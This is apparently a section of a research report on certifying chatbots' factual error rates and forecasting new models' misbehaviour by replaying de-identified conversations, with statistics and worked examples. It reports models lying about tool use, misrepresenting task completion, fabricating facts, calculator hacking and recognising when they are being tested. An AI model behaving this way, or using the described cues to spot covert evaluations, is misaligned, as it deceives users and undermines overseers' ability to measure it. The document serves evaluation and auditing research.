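A certifier can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, a machine labels everything and experts label a random few. The certifier takes the machine's average and subtracts the average amount by which the machine exceeded the experts on those few:

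estimate = *g* − (*g*<sub>few</sub> − *e*<sub>few</sub>).

Here *g* is the share of all claims that the grader marks false. Among the claims that the experts check, *g*<sub>few</sub> is the share that the grader marks false and *e*<sub>few</sub> is the share that the experts mark false. The method works whatever kinds of mistakes the grader makes, as long as the claims that the experts check are drawn at random from the same traffic.

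For the health certificate, suppose the grader labels 200,000 claims and marks 1.2% of them false. Experts check another 5,000 claims, drawn at random, and find 40 false (0.80%). The grader marks 59 of the same 5,000 false (1.18%), including 34 of the experts' 40. The grader therefore overstates the rate in this sample by 0.38 percentage points. Subtracting that from 1.2% gives an estimated error rate of 0.82%.

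The gain in certainty is disappointing. The 5,000 claims contain 31 disagreements (25 false alarms and six misses), and these add nearly as much random noise as the 40 false claims would on their own. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that the original method can do worse than the experts' labels alone when the grader is poor. Their version gives the grader a weight, λ:

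estimate = *e*<sub>few</sub> + λ(*g* − *g*<sub>few</sub>).

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight in this example is about 0.56.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 0.80% | 1.01% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.82% | 1.01% |
| PPI++ | 0.81% | 0.96% |

The chatbot passes under PPI++ and fails under the other two methods. PPI++ is the best of the three, but choosing it after seeing this table would favor the developer, so the certifier has to name the method before sampling. The pass is also uncertain because these bounds use a normal approximation, which is less accurate when faults are few. Feng and colleagues suggest exact (Clopper–Pearson) bounds for rare failures. For the experts' labels alone, the exact bound is 1.04%, and a similar adjustment to PPI++ would probably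 leave its bound very close to 1%.

Statisticians disagree about which family of methods to prefer, mostly because they have different kinds of data in mind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the older Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues argue that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the fault rate differs between the experts' sample and the traffic, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction does not, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

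Suppose the experts in the example had checked claims from October, and the true error rate then doubled from 0.8% to 1.6% in December. The original prediction-powered method, applied to December's machine labels, would give about 1.47%. That bias is tolerable, but it grows as the grader's sensitivity falls. A certifier who can draw a fresh random sample every time should use PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a certifier who has to use an older set of labels, or a set with extra faults added, and has good evidence that the grader behaves the same way on live traffic.

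### How many answers

If a certifier checks *n* claims and finds none false, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. At that rate, a sample of *n* claims would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, so (1 − rate)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The certifier therefore needs about 300 claims with no errors to report that fewer than 1% are false, and about 3,000 answers with no errors to report that fewer than one in 1,000 is false.

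These sample sizes are minimums, and a good chatbot will often fail an audit that uses them. If its true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 claims has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. To give that chatbot an 80% chance of passing on experts' labels alone, the audit would need about 2,000 claims. For a chatbot with an error rate of 0.8%, it would need about 14,000, because that rate is much closer to the limit.

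General advice on small samples is of little use when errors are rare. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to correct a grader, which is a sensible minimum for scores that vary a lot. But if 1% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 15 has an 86% chance of containing no errors, so it would provide almost no information about the errors that the grader misses.

Finding an unknown kind of fault takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 sampled answers. They allowed for up to 10 new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them. The lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, or one answer in 35,000, which corresponds to about 20 expected appearances in the sample. The 3/*n* rule would have given a rate nearly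 seven times lower, but it assumes that one appearance is enough for the search to detect the fault.

### Many answers from one user

All these calculations treat claims as independent, but a chatbot that misunderstands a woman's thyroid medication in one answer may well repeat the mistake in the next five. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

where *k* is the number of claims from each user and ρ is the correlation between them. With 11 claims per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance doubles. The PPI++ bound in the health example then rises from 0.96% to 1.02%, and the chatbot fails. Experts would have to check about 10,000 claims to bring it back down, which at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours.

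When users contribute very different numbers of claims, a cluster bootstrap is more convenient than the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had 65,704 pairs of comments but only 82 papers, so it drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the corrected rate, repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A certifier would draw users instead of papers.

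De-identification makes the uncertainty harder to calculate because it removes the account links that show which conversations came from the same person. The developer could replace each account with a random code used only for this calculation, or sample one conversation per user before removing the links. Sampling one conversation per user is better for privacy but gives light users more weight than their share of the traffic. A certifier would then have to reweight the conversations or state that the rate describes the average user, not the average answer.

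### Faults too rare for a random sample

The health certificate also included a promise that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contained an error likely to cause injury. Suppose 5% of health answers concern doses or drug interactions, and 1% of these contain such an error, compared with 0.02% of the others. The overall rate would then be 0.069%, so a random sample of 4,000 answers would contain about three dangerous errors.

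Stratified sampling finds more of them. The certifier checks 2,000 answers about doses and interactions and 2,000 others, then weights the two rates by their shares of the traffic:

overall rate = 0.05 × dose rate + 0.95 × other rate.

The sample should now contain about 20 dangerous errors, but this improves the estimate less than one might expect. Each error among the dose answers adds 0.0025 percentage points to the estimated overall rate, while each error among the other answers adds 0.0475 points, 19 times as much. The sample of other answers will probably contain no errors, in which case the estimate will be too low. If it contains one, the estimate jumps to almost 0.1%.

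More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated how often models failed at coding tasks by making failures more common and reweighting the results. When the amplified sample covered few of the real failures, some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because one rare failure dominated them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the problem by mixing ordinary samples with the failure-prone ones, which caps the weight of any single failure. For the certificate, this would mean moving some of the experts' time from dose questions to other questions.

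A certifier with access to the model itself can also skew its answers to estimate how often rare failures occur. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method also worked for hallucinations. The method estimates the chance of a bad answer to a particular prompt, so the certifier would still need a representative sample of prompts.

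Forecasting can estimate risks beyond the prompts tested, but less precisely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used 900 prompts to predict how likely the riskiest of 90,000 would be to produce dangerous information. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 for 86% of the misuse cases. A developer could use such a forecast to learn that a dangerous error is likely to appear after launch, but it can't support a certificate, because the true rate could be 1% when the estimate is 0.1%.

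### Other weeks and other users

Error rates also change from week to week, so a certifier should spread the sample over the whole period. If the rate is 0.5% for three weeks and 1.7% in the fourth, the monthly average is 0.8%, but an audit of a single week would give an estimate near 0.5% or 1.7%. The certificate could report the worst week's rate alongside the average, though with a wider interval because it uses about a quarter of the data.

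If the certifier checks results every week and keeps adding expert labels until the upper bound falls below 1%, the chance of wrongly passing a bad model rises above 5%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on combining graders with human labels assumes that earlier results do not influence what is sampled next. Methods for adaptive sampling exist, but a certifier who uses the standard formulas should fix the sample size in advance.

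More data cannot fix the bias from users who opt out of having their conversations analysed. If a share *s* of the traffic comes from users who allow it, the overall rate is

*s* × (rate among users who stay) + (1 − *s*) × (rate among users who opt out),

and the certifier has no data on the last rate. Suppose 30% of health answers go to users who have opted out, and the error rate among the others is exactly 0.8%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.56% to 30.56%. That upper end is absurd, but the overall rate exceeds 1% as soon as the rate among those who opted out passes 1.47%, which is not absurd at all. People who guard their privacy may have rarer conditions, for example, and a chatbot may know less about these.

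A certifier could adjust for differences it can measure, such as language or subscription type, if the developer can lawfully provide totals for all users. This helps only if users who opt out get the same error rate as similar users who stay. The certifier can at least publish the tipping point, 1.47% in this example, and let readers judge whether it is plausible. The simplest solution is to certify only traffic from users who permit the analysis, and to say so prominently.

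### Wording the certificate

NIST, the American standards institute, gives similar guidance. *NIST's New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. The second has a wider interval, but a certificate needs it because users will ask questions that were not in the sample. According to ExecutiveGov, another NIST draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to extend results beyond their intended scope.

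If experts had checked 10,000 claims in the health example and found the same rates, the certificate could keep its original description of the model version, traffic and period, and state the result like this:

"We are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the factual claims in these answers were false. Our best estimate is 0.8%. Version 3 of grader G labelled 200,000 claims, and experts checked a further 10,000 chosen at random. We chose the sample size and correction method before sampling, and allowed for repeated claims from the same users."

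The upper bound belongs in the first sentence because it is the number the evidence supports. A developer would rather advertise the 0.8% estimate, but if that estimate came from 500 claims, its upper bound would be about 1.8%.

"95% confident" means that about one time in 20, the method would wrongly pass a chatbot whose error rate is exactly at the limit. A developer that applied every month with such a chatbot would have a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. The certifier should therefore publish every attempt, including failures, and the certificate should give the number of attempts.

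## Replaying de-identified conversations with a new model

A monthly certificate covers answers that users have already read. To estimate a new model's error rate before release, a developer can replay users' conversations with its predecessor. Williams and colleagues published an early version of this method in December 2025 as "production evaluations". OpenAI piloted it on GPT-5.4 in March 2026, mainly to check for serious regressions, and published a much larger study in June under the name "deployment simulation".

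### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose the daughter who asked about painkillers was talking to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would answer her. A replay takes six steps:

1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent de-identified conversations. One of them is the daughter's second message, which asks whether her father can take some tablets now.
2. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
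3. GPT-5.4 writes the next answer.
4. An automated search looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the answers. OpenAI adds any that matter to its list of categories, then freezes the grading instructions.
5. Automated graders label the answers. The share they flag in each category is the forecast for GPT-5.4.
6. After release, the same graders label GPT-5.4's answers to real users, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

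The last step opens the method to criticism that staged tests mostly avoid, because its forecasts can be proved wrong, as the forecast of 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 answers was. A 5% failure rate on a staged test can't be proved wrong in this way because it doesn't predict anything definite about ordinary use.

The June study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven concern unsafe content or the treatment of vulnerable users, and the other nine include the kinds of deception that OpenAI tracks. None of the 20 covers ordinary factual errors, but OpenAI notes that the technique could estimate any property of a model's answers, so an auditor could use it with a fact-checking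 grader.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler methods. One uses hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relies on these prompts for launch decisions. The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

Replays correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for hard prompts. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and in each the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The comparison includes no honesty categories because OpenAI has hard prompts only for disallowed content.

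The gap between replays and hard prompts narrows when smaller changes are included, with replays right in 20 of 27 cases and hard prompts in 16. Hard prompts were wrong on six of the 13 larger changes, but three of those six concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompts and the study counted the ties as wrong. Excluding extremism, replays were right in nine of 10 cases and hard prompts in seven. Across all 20 categories, including honesty, replays predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

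The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average by the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were simply close to GPT-5.2's.

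The replay was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the larger changes because they matter most for a launch. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and assuming no change is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in them. A better argument for replays is that they can warn a developer of a change before release, which assuming no change can never do.

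An error of this size would matter a lot for the health certificate. If a replay forecast 0.8% false claims and was off by a factor of 1.5, the real rate could be as low as 0.53% or as high as 1.2%. The forecast would have to be below 0.67% to leave room for such an error, and about half of OpenAI's errors were larger. A certifier could use a replay to decide whether a model is worth a full audit, but should base the certificate on real answers.

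### Registered forecasts and later corrections

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. Registration makes it harder for researchers to choose the analysis that flatters their method after seeing the results, but the numbers still changed twice.

After the release, the team made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It reports that none of its members looked at GPT-5.4's real rates until the next day. After seeing those rates, the team found the miscopied rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 and a mistake in its calculation of the hard-prompt forecasts. Both errors had made the replays look better.

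| Forecasts | Replay against no change | Replay against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after improving the replays | Better in 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, after the two corrections | Better in 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

Here *p* is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the replays if they were no better than the alternative. By the usual 5% standard, the forecasts that existed before release beat neither alternative. The final forecasts narrowly beat hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues accept that this doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. To their credit, they published all three rows, even though both corrections weakened their case.

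Hard prompts were also a weak opponent when it came to exact rates. To turn a failure rate on hard prompts (*x*) into a production rate (*q*), the team fitted the line

log *q* = α log *x* + β

separately for each category, using only three earlier models. A line through three points can go badly wrong on a fourth. For help with non-violent crime, this method gave GPT-5.4 a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 answers, when the real rate was 11.4 and the replay forecast was 12.0.

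### Forecasts for the honesty categories

The study's best and worst honesty forecasts were both for GPT-5.4. Rates in this table are per 100,000 answers, and the last two columns show the factor by which each method's forecast differed from the real rate.

| Category | Replay forecast | Real rate | Replay's error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
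| Misrepresented completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| False claims of background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| False claims of first-hand experience | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The replay forecast almost all of the threefold increase in lying about tools since GPT-5.2. OpenAI had no hard prompts for this category, and assuming no change would have missed the increase. However, the figure of 198.2 dates from April, so OpenAI did not have it in this form when it launched the model.

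The replay badly underestimated calculator hacking. Its forecast implied about 12 cases in 700,000 answers, but the graders found about 250. Anyone who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

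The forecast of GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts was also misleading. It was less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate rose by a fifth. This category is hard to measure in replays, partly because of de-identification. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details caused false alarms in this category in its replays for GPT-5.5, and that it might have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. For example, if the pipeline has removed a consultant's name from a letter and the user asks for a reply, a model that fills the gap with a name may appear to be inventing facts. But false alarms would push a forecast up, so they don't explain why the GPT-5.4 forecast was too low.

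These categories also decided the study's main statistical test. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with

score = −[*K* ln *f* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *f*)] / *N*,

where *f* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of answers flagged among *N* real ones. A lower score is better, because it means that the real count would be less surprising if the forecast were right. In units of 0.0001, the replay gained 9.7 over the assumption of no change on lying about tools, but lost 10.0 on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories together cost it only about 0.5.

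The seven forecasts in the table add up to 0.97% of answers and the real rates add up to 1.11%, so the forecast total was too low by a factor of 1.14. That is encouraging for an auditor who needs only an overall rate of deception, but the totals are close partly because overestimates in some categories offset underestimates in others.

A replay can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to grade. In replays with GPT-5.1, the automated search would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. This is only modest evidence that the search works, since it concerns one fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about when it ran the test.

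### Why the replays differed from real use

A forecast can miss because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the model behaves differently in a replay. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered again in conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. In this matched replay the conversations are the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the replay environment. The total error is then the product of two factors:

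forecast / real rate = (forecast / matched replay) × (matched replay / real rate).

The factor for changed conversations (forecast / matched replay) never exceeded about 2.5 in either direction. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

This result is surprising because changed conversations look like the bigger problem. In the painkiller example, GPT-5.4 has to continue from GPT-5.2's first answer. If it had written that answer itself, it might have warned the daughter about cold-and-flu sachets, and she might never have asked her second question. Such differences apparently matter little between similar models a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold for a model with very different abilities.

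They suspect that the environment caused so much error mainly because the replays ran through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so even a small difference in how the tool works, or in its instructions, could plausibly suppress the behavior.

Developers can cancel some of this error by comparing one replay with another. In the harassment category, the replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two replays gives an estimate for GPT-5.4 of 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54, which is off by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.7. However, this estimate is still lower than GPT-5.2's rate, when the real rate rose, and the correction assumes that the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor.

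OpenAI took this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, comparing its replays with those of GPT-5.5. It forecast that misrepresented completion would fall by about 30% and concealed uncertainty by 10%. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so in 20 categories about two changes would look significant by chance. OpenAI also ran a matched replay of GPT-5.5, in which the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise, so the environment still seems to distort honesty more than it distorts disallowed content.

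Web search would further complicate an audit of factual claims. If the daughter asked in January whether a medicine was in stock and the replay takes place in March, the new model will find March's web pages. The auditor could save the original search results and reuse them whenever the new model sends the same query, but the model may well send a different one.

### Variation from week to week

Weekly variation while a model is in use also limits any forecast, because it is typically larger than the change from one model to the next. We can therefore infer little about a new model from small changes. But Williams and colleagues found that above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger, so the largest jumps tend to come with a release.

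This affects which conversations a developer should replay. For GPT-5.4, the team used conversations from 11 December to 31 January to forecast rates for 12 to 26 March. A long period reduces the effect of any one unusual week, but the team now thinks more recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

The "real" rates come from only two weeks of use, so a forecast might miss them and still be close to the average over the following months. A certifier should ask the developer to measure for longer before judging the forecast.

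### Whether a replay stays covert

For ordinary chat, there is good evidence that a model can't easily tell replays from real use. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replays and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Statements that it was in a test appeared in its reasoning even less often in replays (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in these replays. In a forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier answers aren't its own, but this made little difference when GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations. GPT-5.4 stated awareness of a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers in those replays and 2.2 of every 100,000 real answers.

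Replays of coding work are harder to keep covert. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. The developer usually can't restore all the files, programs and services to their earlier state. It also can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, because the replay could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has another language model play the part of the tools. When the coding agent sends a command, this simulator writes what the tool would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees and gave it four aids:

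- the record of the original task, so that it can return the same result when the agent repeats a command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a task's original ending and a replayed one, in random order, and asked which was real. It chose the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% figure may slightly overstate how realistic the replays are.

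Results from newer models are less reassuring. In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge comparing Astra's replays with the originals picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time.

Simulated tools are one possible cause, since a capable model may notice when a simulator invents a file that doesn't fit the rest of the project or returns an implausible error. Another is that Astra may mention tests more often, even in real work, than the several models that produced the original traffic. Both models in the replays did the same tasks with simulated tools, yet Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as Sol, so at least part of the gap reflects the model. OpenAI did not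 give Sol's rate in real work, but if it were about 0.76%, the replay would have multiplied it by 3.7, and the difference between the two models would account for a further factor of 3.4.

OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative about awareness than the comparison with mixed traffic. This is debatable, because the judge was a different model comparing two finished records, and it may have recognised Astra's style rather than spotted a fake tool. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming, the wider category of reasoning about oversight, in production and in replays. That suggests the replays were realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with a twelvefold difference in awareness. Comparing Astra's replays with its real coding work would help settle the question.

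Astra also behaved better than Sol in these replays, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour compared with Sol's 73, or 53% fewer. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although Astra could have recognised other replays as tests without saying so in its reasoning.

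For the health certificate, the results from ordinary chat matter more, since most questions about painkillers need no more than a web search. An auditor should still measure awareness separately in conversations that use tools, because an average over all chats could hide a problem there.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay can cover only the conversations the developer is able and allowed to use. OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, left out conversations that included images or other media. Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on the model's new features. If a model is the first that can connect to a patient's medical records, replaying its predecessor's conversations won't show how it misreads those records.

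Each replay also produces only one answer, so it can't show whether the chatbot would correct itself or stand by its mistake when the daughter objected. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their categories describe faults in single answers. To measure the share of whole conversations that contain an error, an auditor would need the later turns, and therefore a simulated user who reacts as a real one would.

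Replaying conversations will miss most rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release because it had changed the replay software too much in the meantime. It promised to make such checks a priority. A certifier should require the developer to keep a working copy of the old software until the forecast has been scored. Otherwise, the developer could avoid an embarrassing result by upgrading the software.

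For now, only the developer can run the full method, because nobody else has both its recent private conversations and its unreleased model. Outsiders can replay only conversations that users have agreed to make public.

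## Conversations that are already public

Outsiders can get real conversations from three sources: chats that users have let researchers publish, exchanges with a chatbot on a social network where anyone can read its answers, and chat histories that users download and donate.

### What WildChat can predict

The main public collection is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users needed no account, but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm it before they could type anything. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They used automated tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details before release.

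OpenAI has used its private data to check how much an outsider could learn from WildChat. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The WildChat rates differed from the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, while replays of recent private conversations differed by a factor of 1.75.

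This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old, but it is still too imprecise for the health certificate. If a WildChat replay gave an error rate of 0.8% and was off by a factor of 2.44, the real rate could be as low as 0.33% or as high as 1.95%. As with the private replays, OpenAI didn't test ordinary factual errors.

WildChat is only a modest guide to which of two models behaves better, with 63.9% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. But it can reveal faults specific to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll found that calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 was about as common in WildChat replays as in real use, even though people had written the prompts long before any model did this.

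OpenAI also graded the answers without the chain of thought, as most outsiders would have to. For misaligned behaviour such as deception, the average error in the paper rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). In the blog post by Sheahan and Carroll, which adds o3 and GPT-5, it rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, so an outside auditor probably shouldn't publish a rate for that category.

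Sheahan and Carroll also report errors about 37 times as large in six categories they associate with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of the difference. But the six categories include the ones an honesty audit needs most: fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresented completion and lying about tools.

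Some of these errors are due to the conversations themselves. About two-thirds of the conversations OpenAI sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. When Zhao and colleagues classified 1,000 English conversations by their opening message, 61.9% were requests for help with writing and only 6.3% for factual information. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which looked for failures in WildChat's original answers, counted about 478,000 English conversations. These figures suggest that about 30,000 open with a factual question, and far fewer with a health question. People might well hesitate to describe a relative's medicines to a chatbot that has just asked to publish the conversation.

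Newer collections have other problems. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period and used only data from before September 2024. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots and which publishes their conversations. The site withholds a whole conversation if a language model detects personal or sensitive information in it, which happens about 5% of the time. This protects users better than deleting names does, but probably removes a disproportionate share of health questions.

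### Comparing models from different developers

Anyone can use a public collection of conversations to test competing models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any answer it considered misaligned. They didn't give it a list of faults to look for, because developers have different rules about what a model may say.

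An OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, which follow similar policies, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. When they repeated the grading with o3, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

A comparison with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke dangerous behaviour, is more reassuring. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. If the OpenAI judge had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, those models should have ranked noticeably higher on WildChat than in Petri. Using a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison would be a better check, and easy to do.

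Even a fair ranking would not give a certifier an error rate, and "misaligned" covers much more than false statements. This work checks WildChat rates against private traffic only for OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues warn that WildChat may predict other developers' models less well, because its conversations are with older OpenAI models.

Outsiders also usually test a model through the developer's API rather than the consumer product. OpenAI's validation included the safety systems around its models in ChatGPT, which an outsider's replay would lack. The API and the product can also differ in their instructions and search tools, so a certificate for a product must be based on answers from that product.

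### Grok's replies on X

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, so auditors have a large supply of original answers that they can judge covertly, without replaying the conversations.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English fact-check requests that users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. For 100 of the posts, they compared the chatbots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better than the public bot, so an auditor shouldn't substitute one for the other.

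*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises a later version of the study, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Its 42% disagreement rate is therefore not the share of its answers that were false, since the fact-checkers disagreed with each other nearly as often.

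Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write and rate, offer a cheaper comparison. X displays a note beneath a post if enough raters with different views find it helpful. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of requests such as "is this true" from January and February 2026, 47,899 in all. They looked for notes on the posts that users were asking about, leaving out deleted posts and replies.

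X had displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and on 1.6% of those it rated true. Grok gave the two ratings about equally often, so it had rated roughly a fifth of the posts with notes as true. That share overstates its errors, because 37.4% of the notes on those posts added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim. Grok and the notes therefore conflicted on about one in eight of the posts with notes.

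This figure covers few of Grok's answers, since only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note. It also misses cases where Grok wrongly calls a true post false, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Wack and Warren's second check covered both "true" and "false" verdicts. A Perplexity model with web search agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, among the posts it could resolve, but the two chatbots may rely on the same sources.

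A chatbot can also draw its answers from the same notes an auditor uses to check them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by a group that investigates disinformation, examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, while others denied it, sometimes within the same minute. Grok then started citing the note, and its accuracy improved. An auditor who counted the later replies would overestimate how accurate Grok is without a note.

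This is easy to avoid by using only replies from before the note. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 55 of the 968 posts with displayed notes had one before the first question to Grok. Notes written by AI are a harder problem. The news site Indicator reports that automated writers' share of "helpful" notes rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January. If those writers rely on similar models, their notes are a less independent check on Grok.

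The 312 replies answer nearly the same question, so an auditor can also use them to measure how often Grok gives users the wrong answer. Replaying each conversation only once would miss this, because a single reply could be right or wrong largely by luck.

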